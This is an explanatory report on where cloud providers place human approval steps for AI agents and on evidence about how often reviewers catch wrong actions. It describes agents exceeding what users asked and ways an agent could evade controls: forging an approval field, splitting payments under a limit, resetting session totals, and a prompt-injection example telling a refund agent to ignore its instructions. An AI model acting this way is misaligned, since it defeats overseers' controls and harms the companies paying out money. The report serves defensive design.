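# Human review of AI decisions: what cloud providers recommend and what the evidence supports

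## What do cloud providers mean by a human in the loop?

In a human-in-the-loop design, an automated system stops at a chosen point and a person must decide before it continues. This has become a practical concern for companies that use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by calling software tools. An AI agent in customer service might look up an order, read the returns policy and issue a refund. An action is anything the agent does to the outside world, such as issuing the refund. At an approval step, the system holds an action until a person, called the reviewer, approves or rejects it.

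Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, storage and ready-made software over the internet, give detailed advice on where to put approval steps. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud. Their customers build agents from rented parts, such as a language model, databases and a service that runs the steps in order. The customer decides how to combine the parts and what the finished agent may do. Even if each part is sound, the customer can easily build an unsafe system. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, describes responsibility for the risks of agents as spread across developers, the organizations that deploy them, cloud platform providers and open-source projects. Giving design advice is one way for a provider to meet its share of this responsibility.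 The advice is also a guide to the provider's products, since most of the recommendations name a service the customer can rent to carry them out.

Unlike earlier generative AI, agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to, according to Bengio and colleagues. An agent can pick the wrong tool or give the right tool the wrong values. AWS says in a blog post that agents can often correct themselves by trying again, which may be acceptable for a non-critical task but is risky when the task changes a business database.

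### One refund from proposal to execution

Microsoft's *Configure audit workflows for regulated decisions*, a unit of an online training module, includes a sample record of one case from start to finish at a fictional company, Adventure Works.

A customer wants to return an order 42 days after delivery. The agent consults the order database, the customer's profile and the returns policy. The request falls outside the period the policy allows, but the agent proposes an exception, because the customer has seven years of history and gold status and an early support ticket reported that the product arrived damaged. The agent gives its proposal a confidence score of 0.72, which the system adjusts to a calibrated 0.68. (If the calibration is good, proposals with that score turn out right about 68 times in 100.)

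Because the request is outside the policy period, the system holds the refund and asks for a reviewer. The amount, 249.99 dollars, would also have required approval, since in the quiz that closes the module Microsoft has Adventure Works require human approval above 200 dollars. According to Microsoft's *Summary* of the module, the reviewer receives the request as a card in Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, with the context needed to judge it. The record starts at 14:32. At 16:15 the reviewer approves the request and comments that the damage report and the customer's history justify the exception. Twenty-three seconds later the system has issued a return label, scheduled the refund and notified the customer, none of which it would have done if the reviewer had refused.

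The pause takes some engineering, because a program should not have to sit in a computer's memory for an hour and 43 minutes while somebody finishes lunch. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one method, which uses Step Functions, an AWS service that runs a process as a series of steps:

1. The workflow reaches the approval step, issues a token that identifies this one paused task, and stops.
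2. A separate approval application receives the token and presents the case to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer decides, and the application returns the token with a message of success or failure.
4. The workflow picks up from where it stopped.

The reviewer normally has no direct access to the workflow. The application holds the credentials and acts on the reviewer's behalf. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for fraud detection, in which the workflow pauses at a review step and resumes from a saved checkpoint once an analyst has decided. A Microsoft quiz question shows why the state needs to be saved. It describes a hypothetical agent that keeps pending requests in memory and loses several when the cloud platform shuts down idle machines. A workflow service that stores the requests elsewhere would have kept them.

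Who acts as reviewer depends on the application. An agent built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service, can pause before calling a function and send the function's name and input values to the surrounding application, which asks the user to approve or reject the call. A second option, return of control, hands the whole function call to the application, which can check it, change the values or refuse it. AWS considers both options better suited to cases where the user is also the approver, and recommends the token method where reviewers have a separate role. A refund, for example, needs a separate reviewer because the customer would always approve it.

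### Stopping for a person and being watched by one

In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts without waiting, while a person watches and can step in. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into risk tiers, and all actions in a tier get the same degree of review. Some actions run autonomously, some proceed while an operator is notified, and the riskiest wait for explicit approval. The middle tier comes close to human-on-the-loop, but notification is only useful as oversight if the operator can also stop or undo the action. In the refund example, the money may already have gone by the time the operator reads the notification, and would then have to be recovered.

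The same company can offer both designs in one product. Kiro, AWS's software development tool, has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before the tool applies it, and an autopilot mode, in which the tool has full autonomy over work the user trusts it to do. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, by Huang, summarizes a more general AWS scale, the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix. At the lowest level, people start read-only operations that follow a fixed path. At the next, a person must approve every action. Above that, a person starts the task and the agent completes it, with optional human guidance. At the top, the agent starts its own work and people keep only strategic oversight. Human-in-the-loop in the strict sense covers only part of this scale, and a single agent may need different oversight for different actions.

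Google's use of the term is wider in one respect, because its reasons for bringing in a person include subjective feedback on creative work, which has little to do with preventing harm. In Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system*, the agent pauses at a predefined checkpoint and waits for a person to approve a decision, correct an error or supply input it needs. Google's main example is an agent that removes identifying health information from a patient dataset, then waits for a compliance officer to check the dataset and approve its release to researchers.

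Readers of the Google guide can also mistake an automated check for a human one. In its "review and critique" pattern, the reviewer is a second AI agent, which can approve the first agent's output, reject it or send it back for revision. Google's refund example doesn't involve a human reviewer either. Two agents verify the purchaser and the refund's eligibility at the same time, and another agent pays the refund if the customer qualifies. Google uses this example to explain branching logic, so it would be unfair to read it as advice that refunds need no review, but a developer who copied the diagram would build a system in which no person approves the payment.

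Two of the providers, AWS and Microsoft, expect the amount of human review to fall with experience. At the *re:Invent 2025* conference, Dhiraj Mahapatro of AWS presented a progression from high oversight towards what the session notes call "justified autonomy". Microsoft describes a system that learns from each human intervention and so needs fewer of them. But AWS also writes, in the *Conclusion* to its guidance on agents, that human oversight "remains essential", and its stated aim is to apply human judgment where it matters most.

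### Older forms of review

Business software had approval steps long before it had AI agents. Microsoft's *Workflow with a manual decision*, from the documentation for its Dynamics AX 2012 accounting and operations software, describes an employee submitting a $12,000 expense report, which goes into a queue that another department monitors. With machine learning, people also began to review uncertain predictions. AWS designed Amazon Augmented AI, and Google designed a review feature in its Document AI service, so that customers could send these predictions to people, for example when a model had trouble reading a field on a scanned form. Those reviewers correct data, while the reviewer of an agent's action has to judge whether the action should happen at all, often relying on the agent's own explanation of why it should.

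### Who wrote the advice, and for whom

The AWS Well-Architected Agentic AI Lens is the most detailed of the three main documents. The Well-Architected Framework is AWS's general design advice, and a "lens" applies it to one kind of system. AWS published a Generative AI Lens on April 15, 2025, and added a section on agentic AI on November 19 (AWS, *Document revisions*, 2025). It later published the separate lens for agents, which it has since used to assess a July 28, 2026 change to MCP, a protocol that connects AI systems to tools. AWS's *Contributors* page lists 30 people, all AWS staff. Most are solutions architects, the engineers who help customers design their systems, and the others include consultants, managers and technical writers. They write for teams that build and run agents.

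Two pages of the lens deal directly with approval, one for security and the other for reliability, and others touch on it. AWS rates the risk of ignoring either of the two main pages as high. *Appendix A*, which lists every recommendation in the lens with its rating, shows a medium rating for managing reviewers' mental load, giving them clear indicators of confidence and using several reviewers for critical operations. AWS therefore treats a missing approval step as a more serious fault than one with overloaded reviewers, even though its security page warns that reviewer fatigue leads to rubber-stamping.

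Google Cloud's guide has a broader subject and is meant for readers who already know how agentic systems work and need to choose an architecture. Samantha He, a technical writer, wrote it, and 16 others contributed, including software engineers, developer advocates and a product manager. Human-in-the-loop is one of a dozen patterns in the guide. Three paragraphs explain when to use it and mention one drawback, the work of building and maintaining a separate system through which people can respond. The guide doesn't cover what to show the reviewer or how long to wait for an answer.

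The third document is a Microsoft course module, *Design human-in-the-loop approval workflows with Power Automate and Microsoft Teams*. It teaches how to pass uncertain decisions to a person, build the approval workflow, improve the agent from reviewers' feedback and keep records for auditors. Microsoft labels the module as advanced and intends it for AI engineers and solution architects. Students should already have built systems of several agents on Microsoft's platform, know Python and have a basic grasp of compliance requirements. The module names no individual author, but its sample record is dated April 7, 2026, which gives a rough idea of its age.

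All three are advice, which a customer may reject unless the law or the provider's contract separately requires it. AWS tells teams to adapt its guidance to their own technology and operational requirements, and Google offers its questions as a starting point.

### What the recommendations rest on

AWS describes its best practices as "the collective experience of teams who have navigated these challenges in production". For the earlier Generative AI Lens, it cited lessons from thousands of customer implementations. Such experience is a respectable basis for engineering advice, and people who have watched many systems fail may well know things that no experiment has tested. But AWS does not publish it in a form that outsiders could examine. In the main text of its two pages on human review, AWS cites no studies and refers readers only to its own documents. Yet it opens the security page by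 stating as fact that sending every action to a human produces rubber-stamp approvals. It gives no figure for how often this happens or how many requests a reviewer can handle before it does.

Google states in its guide that the human-in-the-loop pattern improves safety and reliability, but cites no source for this. The only research paper linked in the guide is about the ReAct pattern, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and has no bearing on human review.

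Microsoft's unit on audit workflows and its summary both give rejection rates for a made-up company, Adventure Works, and neither cites a study. In the summary, Microsoft writes that feedback from reviewers cut the share of proposals they rejected from 28% to 12% over six months. In the audit unit, it writes that rejection rates of 12–15% "confirm that oversight is genuine". Microsoft has used Adventure Works as an example since at least the Dynamics AX 2012 documentation, and also uses it in a related lesson on reducing the cost of agents. The figures show students what a monthly report might look like, but they are not evidence that the method works. Even in a real company, a fall from 28% to 12% would be hard to interpret, because a rejection rate drops when the agent makes better proposals and also when reviewers stop reading them.

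## Which decisions do the providers say should wait for a person?

AWS, Microsoft and Google all say large payments should wait for a person. They disagree about small payments and routine changes to records, and they give different weight to an agent's confidence in its own proposal. The dollar limits in their documents are examples that each customer has to replace with its own.

### AWS's two sets of tiers

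On the security page of its Agentic AI Lens, AWS sorts actions mainly by what they do. Read-only operations, such as looking up an order, run without review. Low-risk writes (minor changes to stored data) need approval from one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions of data and messages to people outside the company need stricter approval, but AWS lets the customer decide what form that takes. The customer can require several reviewers, an "out-of-band" confirmation (one that reaches the reviewer through a separate channel, such as a phone call) or just a single reviewer. A company could therefore follow the advice and still give a 50,000-dollar transfer the same one-person review as a corrected postcode.

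On the reliability page, AWS sorts actions into its three tiers by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions need only a notification, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Even a minor action has to wait if it can't be undone.

The two schemes conflict over ordinary writes. Suppose an agent corrects a misspelled street name in a customer's record, and the database keeps the old value. Under the reliability scheme, the agent makes the correction alone because it is low-risk and reversible. Under the security scheme, a reviewer has to approve even a low-risk write like this one first. If the agent makes 300 such corrections a day, reviewers receive 300 requests under the security scheme and none under the reliability scheme. A medium-risk write requires approval under the security scheme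 but only a notification under the reliability scheme. AWS warns on both pages against sending routine work to people, but doesn't explain on either which scheme should prevail.

AWS has further tiers for other purposes. In AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, they apply to changes in the agent itself, such as a new prompt or a new model, and have no bearing on single actions. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a blog post about public benefits, describes a scheme based on the agent's track record:

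- In assist mode, a caseworker approves every decision the agent drafts.
- In supervised mode, the agent settles routine cases alone. People decide the edge cases, the denials and anything below a confidence threshold.
- In autonomous mode, the agent has full authority, but only over types of case where it has kept its errors within an acceptable rate.

Under this scheme, an action that needs approval in March can go ahead without it in September. AWS also sends denials to a person in supervised mode, because a family can lose its benefits through a wrong denial. Schemes based on payments can miss this kind of error, since a dollar limit doesn't stop an agent from wrongly refusing a refund.

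### Why fixed rules choose the tier

AWS assigns an action to a tier based on two fixed properties, the kind of action and the resource it touches. It also uses signals available only when the request arrives, including request frequency, time of day, source location and any recent anomalies. For example, a refund that needs one reviewer at noon might need two at 3 a.m. if it follows forty other refunds in the same hour.

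AWS wants deterministic logic, rules that always give the same answer for the same facts, to make this decision. A language model is unreliable here because it may read the same untrusted content as the agent. A customer could claim in an email that the refund is routine and already approved by a manager, and a model that read the email might put the refund in a lower tier. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. AWS allows a language model to suggest a tier, provided the deterministic layer checks it. A cautious team could let the model raise the tier but never lower it.

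Google's staff give similar advice. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) says that current language models do not rigorously separate their instructions from the outside material they read, and recommends rules that operate outside the model. In an example from *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), a customer with a $149 order tells a refund agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $10,000. The developer could put a rule in the agent's standing instructions never to refund more than the order total, but an attacker may get round it. A fixed check between the agent and the database applies the limit regardless of what the customer writes.

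Microsoft sells a product that is in tension with this advice. In "AI approvals", an AI step approves or rejects expense claims according to whether they meet policy thresholds and have valid receipts. Receipts are the kind of untrusted content AWS means, because the person claiming the money supplies them.

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules also have weaknesses. Writing rules for every action an agent might take is hard, and a simple rule lacks context. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering the summary the user wanted or leaking the document to an attacker. A rule also depends on the facts it receives. If a customer invents a story about a damaged parcel and the agent believes it, the agent will submit an ordinary refund for a typical amount. Deterministic classification makes it harder for an attacker to move a request into a lower tier,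 but it doesn't establish that the request is justified.

### Enforcing the tiers with Cedar

AWS recommends that customers write their tiers as policies in Cedar, its open-source language for rules about who may do what. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, enforces the policies. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a gateway intercepts each request the agent sends through it and checks the request against the policies before the agent can use a tool. Because the check happens outside the agent's code, a hijacked agent cannot skip it. The check covers only tools that the agent reaches through the gateway.

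According to AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a Cedar policy either permits or forbids a request. The gateway blocks any request that no policy permits, and one matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". In AWS's sample, a refund agent may process refunds of less than 500 dollars.

The reliability page sorts actions into three tiers (autonomous, notify and approve), but a Cedar policy can only permit or forbid a request. The policy can simply permit autonomous actions. It can also permit notify actions, but another part of the system has to send the notification. The approve tier is the hardest to implement because Cedar evaluates each request separately and gives the same answer to identical requests, whatever happened before (InfoQ, 2026). If the gateway refuses a refund because nobody has approved it, it will refuse the identical request after a manager has approved it.

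One way around this is to include the approval in the request. AWS suggests wording a condition as, for example, "only when approval status is approved-by-manager". But AWS also documents that a policy can use little information about a request beyond the tool's input parameters, which the agent normally fills in. Unless another component sets or verifies the approval field, the agent could fill in the manager's approval itself.

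AWS now has a more direct method in Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on what has already happened in a session. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a sample rule for selling shares. In use, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls an approval tool, giving the stock and the number of shares.
2. The tool returns a decision, and the policy engine records it.
3. The agent asks to sell the shares.
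4. The engine looks for an approval from the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares. If it finds one it permits the sale, and otherwise it refuses.

If the details didn't have to match, an agent could get approval to sell ten shares and then sell ten thousand. But the rule doesn't ensure that a person made the decision, which depends on what the approval tool does. One sample in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a single transfer per approval, but it uses the agent's own lookup of an account balance to stand in for the approval. If a developer copied the sample unchanged, the sequence would work without anyone reviewing the transfer. AWS also notes that these policies can count approvals but can't verify whether they came from different people, so a count alone can't enforce a tier that requires several reviewers.

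An agent can get around a dollar limit by splitting a payment, and session history helps prevent this. Under a 200-dollar limit, for example, an agent could avoid needing approval for a 350-dollar refund by issuing two refunds of 175 dollars. One AWS sample adds up the transfers made in the past five minutes and blocks any request that brings the total to 3,000 dollars or more, such as the third of three 1,000-dollar transfers. But the total covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier, so a caller can reset the total by starting a new session. Starting a new session doesn't get around an approval requirement, because the new session contains no approvals and the engine refuses the action until someone approves it again.

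The policy languages also cover only some of the request-time signals AWS recommends. Plain Cedar can use the time of day, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, and Dogwood can count how often an action has occurred in a session. AWS does not document source location or recent anomalies as inputs for these policies, so a customer would probably have to write its own code to handle them. The AWS blog post on benefits describes such code, which examines each action as it happens. In one example, the code refers a case to a supervisor when the agent proposes a denial and the family has a child younger than five.

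AWS lets developers describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into a Cedar policy. According to AWS, a separate program then checks the policy by mathematical reasoning. This program can detect that a policy permits too much or could never apply, but not that the company wrote 500 dollars when it meant 200. A team can test a new temporal policy in log-only mode, in which the engine records what it would have decided without blocking anything. This would also give the team a rough idea of how many requests its reviewers will receive.

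### The filter before the reviewer

AWS recommends screening cases automatically with Bedrock Guardrails before a person reviews them. The service checks an agent's inputs and outputs for content the customer has prohibited and removes clear violations, so reviewers should see only "the genuinely ambiguous cases".

In June 2026 AWS connected the filter to the gateway, which can now evaluate Guardrails results as part of its policies, outside the agent's code (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A policy can combine a score for harmful content or for a suspected prompt attack with ordinary conditions. One AWS sample permits a transfer only if the request's text contains no account number, the session's transfers over 24 hours stay below $60,000, and the caller is not in a blocked group.

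A filter of this kind checks for forbidden content, so it would not catch an unjustified refund request that is politely worded. It may also miss attacks. Díaz and colleagues describe similar checks by small AI models trained to spot signs of an attack, and warn that new attacks can still get past them. No reviewer sees the requests that are wrongly blocked, so a company would have to inspect a sample of blocked requests to find out how many it should have allowed.

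The filter and the tiers also use different criteria to select cases. A large payment belongs in the approve tier because a mistake would be expensive, even when the payment's details are clear. A team that took AWS's phrase about ambiguous cases literally might release clear but high-stakes actions that the tiers would have held.

### Standing approvals for repeated operations

Reviewers who see the same harmless request every day will want to approve it permanently. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant. The reviewer approves a pattern, and later operations that match it proceed without another request. AWS considers such grants useful for routine work but points out that they change when a person makes the judgment. The reviewer judges the pattern when making the grant, without seeing the later cases.

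AWS therefore sets limits on them:

- Each grant should cover a specific command, a specific resource or inputs of a specific form.
- Higher-risk operations should be ineligible, or a reviewer should have to confirm the grant again at set intervals.
- The company should be able to audit every grant and revoke it.
- Nobody should issue a wildcard grant, which approves all future operations of one type whatever their details.

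Permission to restart one named test server would meet the first condition, but permission to restart any server would be a wildcard. AWS doesn't suggest how long the intervals should be.

Standing approvals reduce the conflict between AWS's two schemes. Under the security scheme, a reviewer must approve the agent's first correction to a street name, but could then give standing approval for corrections to that one field. The agent would then make those corrections without review, much as the reliability scheme allows from the start. Standing approval is harder to give for refunds, because AWS counts financial transactions among the higher-risk operations.

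A standing approval is also based on what the reviewer knew about the agent when granting it. In its guidance on changes to agents, AWS treats a new model as high-risk and asks for approval from a technical lead and a business owner. It would make sense to reconsider standing approvals at the same time, though AWS does not mention this.

### Microsoft's triggers and classes

Microsoft's training module lists four signals that can send a proposal to a person: low confidence, financial impact, a conflict with company policy limits, and ambiguity. It tells students to calibrate the confidence scores against the agent's accuracy, because an agent that reports a confidence of 0.91 but is right only 70% of the time would otherwise pass a threshold of 0.75 when it should fail.

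Confidence is the least dependable of the four signals, because a model that misinterprets a rule can still produce a high confidence score. In a Microsoft quiz question that uses invented data, Adventure Works examines proposals that reviewers rejected despite scores above 0.85. It finds that 78% of them concern requests to waive the 30-day return window for particular kinds of product. A threshold of 0.75 would have let all of these proposals through without review. Reviewers saw them only because something other than low confidence had sent them for review.

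More than one signal can apply to the same case. The refund in Microsoft's sample record fell outside the return period and exceeded the $200 limit, and its calibrated confidence of 0.68 was below the quiz's threshold of 0.75.

Alongside these signals, Microsoft divides decisions into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Product information, order status, shipping quotes | None |
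| Notable | Returns within policy, discount codes, password resets | None, within set bounds |
| Auditable | Policy exceptions, refunds above a threshold, bulk operations, changes of account status | Required |
| Regulated | Requests for personal data, fraud investigations, account closures for compliance reasons | Required, with legal review |

Microsoft's classes depend on the business meaning of a decision, whereas AWS's security tiers depend on the technical operation. For example, when a customer requests a copy of their personal data, Microsoft requires human and legal review of the whole decision. AWS would let the agent find the data alone, because that is a read-only operation, and would call for review only when the agent sent the data out. AWS is stricter about password resets. Its security baseline would call for at least one reviewer because a reset changes stored data, whereas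 Microsoft requires no review within set bounds. AWS's scheme is safer here, because a criminal who can talk an agent into resetting a password may gain control of an account.

Microsoft's two numerical limits together can also send a refund to review while allowing another with a larger expected loss. Suppose the confidence scores are well calibrated and a wrong refund loses the full amount. A $350 refund at 0.91 confidence then has an expected loss of 0.09 × $350, or $31.50, and Adventure Works holds it for review. A $190 refund within the return policy at 0.76 confidence has an expected loss of 0.24 × $190, or $45.60, and satisfies both limits. A company could avoid this by setting a single limit on expected loss. It would still have good reason to keep a separate cap on the amount, because the expected loss is calculated from the confidence score, and a successful prompt injection could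 cause the agent to give a fraudulent refund a very high score.

### Google's checkpoints and rules

Google Cloud's design guide tells developers to consider human involvement if a task includes high-stakes decisions, safety-critical operations or subjective approvals. Its examples include approving a large financial transaction and validating the summary of a sensitive document. The developer chooses where to put the checkpoint. The guide has no counterpart to Microsoft's four classes, gives no figure for a large transaction, and does not explain how to decide which actions need review.

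In Google's security paper, Díaz and colleagues want explicit human confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing significant payments or changing security settings. In their design, a policy engine between the agent and its tools can allow an action, block it or, unlike Cedar's permit and forbid, directly ask the user to confirm. The engine's rules can depend on the action's inherent risk, the current context and the agent's earlier actions. In one example, the engine blocks purchases above $500 and asks for confirmation of those between $100 and $500. In another, an agent that has just processed data from a suspicious source needs the user's approval to send an email outside the company.

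In these examples the user confirms the action, which is reasonable when the agent is spending the user's own money. A refund agent spends the company's money at a customer's request, so a company adapting the design would need an employee to confirm instead.

Google's newer material for developers gives thresholds for individual cases but no general set of tiers. *使用 Antigravity 和 Agents CLI 为 ADK 2.0 环境智能体添加 Vibecode*, the Chinese version of a Google tutorial, describes an agent that handles expense claims. Ordinary code approves claims below 100 dollars. For claims of 100 dollars or more, a language model analyzes the risk to inform a human reviewer, and the workflow then waits for that person. The amount alone determines whether a claim needs review, which fits AWS's advice on deterministic rules. *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval* (2026) demonstrates two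 forms of approval in Google's Agent Development Kit, a simple yes or no and a more sophisticated option. Its example agent must get permission before it publishes a tutorial, and the developer chooses which actions need approval. Google's design for warranty claims uses a request-time signal instead of a fixed limit. The agent refers anomalous patterns to fraud specialists before it arranges any shipment.

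Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* classifies whole agents by how they operate. In its "Human-in-the-Middle" mode, a person must approve every action. Google Cloud presents this mode as one of two main ways to run an agent, though it warns that people can make mistakes when they approve the agent's suggestions. AWS lists the same arrangement as a practice to avoid.

The refund agent that Saboo and Dong built has no approval step. Its gateway either allows a request or blocks it. The sample rule blocks any update to the orders table that does not contain the figure 149.00. The agent is also supposed to deduct restocking fees, so the rule would block a legitimate refund of 134.10 dollars. The code is a simplified demonstration, but the failure shows why a system needs a way to send a person the valid requests that its developers did not foresee.

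### A 350-dollar refund exception

In its quiz, Microsoft describes an agent that proposes to approve a 350-dollar return exception for a customer with gold status. The agent's confidence is 0.91. Adventure Works sends proposals to a person when confidence falls below 0.75 or the amount exceeds 200 dollars. The amount alone is enough to require review here, whatever the agent's confidence or the customer's status. The request would need review even at 150 dollars, because exceptions to the returns policy are in the auditable class.

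Under AWS's security scheme, the refund is a financial transaction and needs stricter approval. AWS doesn't list confidence among that scheme's signals, so a score of 0.99 would not change the result. Under the reliability scheme, the result depends on how serious and how reversible the company considers a refund. A company with a procedure for reversing refunds within 30 days, like the one at Adventure Works, might rate a 350-dollar refund as medium-risk and reversible, in which case the agent would pay it and notify an operator. A company that doubted it could recover the money would make the agent wait for a person.

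AWS's sample policies give different results again. The policy that permits refunds below 500 dollars would let this one through, as would another AWS sample with a limit of 1,000 dollars. Neither policy checks whether the request is an exception. A Cedar policy could do so only if the refund tool's inputs included the relevant facts, such as the number of days since delivery. The sample policy in the AWS blog post on benefits permits automatic approval of a routine renewal only at a confidence of 0.92 or more, so a case with a score of 0.91 would go to a caseworker. As written, that sample does not fit AWS's documented restrictions on AgentCore policies, because it reads a confidence score from outside the tool's inputs. These policies are all meant to teach the policy language, so a company should not treat their limits as recommendations.

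Google's documents also give conflicting guidance. If a company applied the purchase limits from Díaz and colleagues to refunds, the engine would ask for confirmation of the 350-dollar refund, since the amount is between 100 and 500 dollars. The refund workflow in the Google Cloud design guide would instead send customers who fail its eligibility check to a separate agent that considers store credit. A customer who asked for an exception would presumably fail that check, so the agent would not pay the refund, and no person would hear the customer's reasons.

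| Scheme | What decides | Runs without approval | Waits for a person | The 350-dollar exception at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, security page | Type of action and resource, plus signals at request time | Read-only operations | Low-risk writes (one reviewer); payments, deletions and outside messages (stricter approval) | Waits, whatever the confidence |
| AWS, reliability page | Impact and reversibility | Low-risk, reversible actions; medium-risk actions, with a notification | High-risk or irreversible actions | Depends on how the company rates a refund |
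| Microsoft, training module | Class of decision, plus confidence, money, policy limits and ambiguity | Routine and notable decisions, unless a trigger applies | Auditable decisions; regulated decisions, with legal review | Waits, because of the amount and because it is an exception |
| Google Cloud, design guide | The developer's choice of checkpoint | Steps without a checkpoint | Examples include large transactions and the release of sensitive data | Unclear, since the guide gives no figure for "large" |
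| Díaz and colleagues | Inherent risk, context and earlier actions | Actions that the rules allow | Critical or irreversible actions | Waits, if the sample limits for purchases also cover refunds |

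## How often do reviewers catch a wrong decision?

An approval step prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects the proposals that are wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that reviewers reject. A company cannot calculate it from approval records alone, because it also needs to know which proposals were wrong. Reviewers who reject 3 of every 100 proposals have a detection rate of 100% if those three were the only wrong ones, but zero if those three were good and the reviewers approved three wrong ones. Researchers therefore usually plant errors and count how many of them the reviewers find.

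Reviewers miss errors for several reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can affect even the first request of the day. Another is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Some errors are also hard to see, whether a person or a machine made them.

### Approving commands from a coding agent

The largest published test of an approval step for AI agents comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's August 7 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

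Most commands are safe, so even careful users would approve most of them. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans for what it will do. Plans are easier to read than shell commands and come up less often, which may be why people engage with them more. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so a rejected plan isn't always a caught error. Neither percentage measures how often users catch a wrong decision.

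Many users also reduce the number of requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Such broad rules are close to the wildcard grants that AWS tells customers never to issue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

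To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

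The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that judges each command in place of the user, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
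|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

A system that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, which is below their overall rate. The same commands may have been hard for both, though six cases are too few to be sure.

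The testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue would explain only part of the failure, because even early in a session the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. If the placement wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been people who approved requests quickly from the start.

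The comparison calls for caution, partly because Anthropic sells the classifier that it compared with people and published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer whose own production database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful than usual.

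Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, or how many the classifier blocked in this test. The second figure matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, so it probably didn't reach 89% by blocking nearly everything. But the same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic wrote that for people who approve every action carefully, switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

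Anthropic also has some field data. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

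The 13.6% figure is a poor guide to refund reviews. Claude Code users are interrupted in other work to approve commands, whereas the reviewer at Adventure Works is asked to judge a case and receives the customer's history. Experiments on people who make such judgments for a living are a closer match.

### Too much trust and too little

When a reviewer approves a wrong proposal, it's hard to tell whether the reviewer trusted the machine too much or would have missed the error anyway. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the two by showing 1,339 teachers in Greece the same wrong proposal under different labels. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either an 8 or a 2. The researchers attributed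 the mark to a colleague for about half of the teachers and to an AI system for the rest, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. When the mark was too low, teachers ended up about 1.4 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given it and about 1.6 if they thought an AI had, a difference of 0.2 points or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject and region, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.3 points, or 22%. This is a fairly pure example of automation bias, because the error was identical and only its supposed source had changed. When the mark was too high, the label made no reliable difference.

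The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but was unclear among other teachers. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so this is weak evidence that a company should prefer older or less technical reviewers. The result does count against the assumption that people who know technology well will supervise it best.

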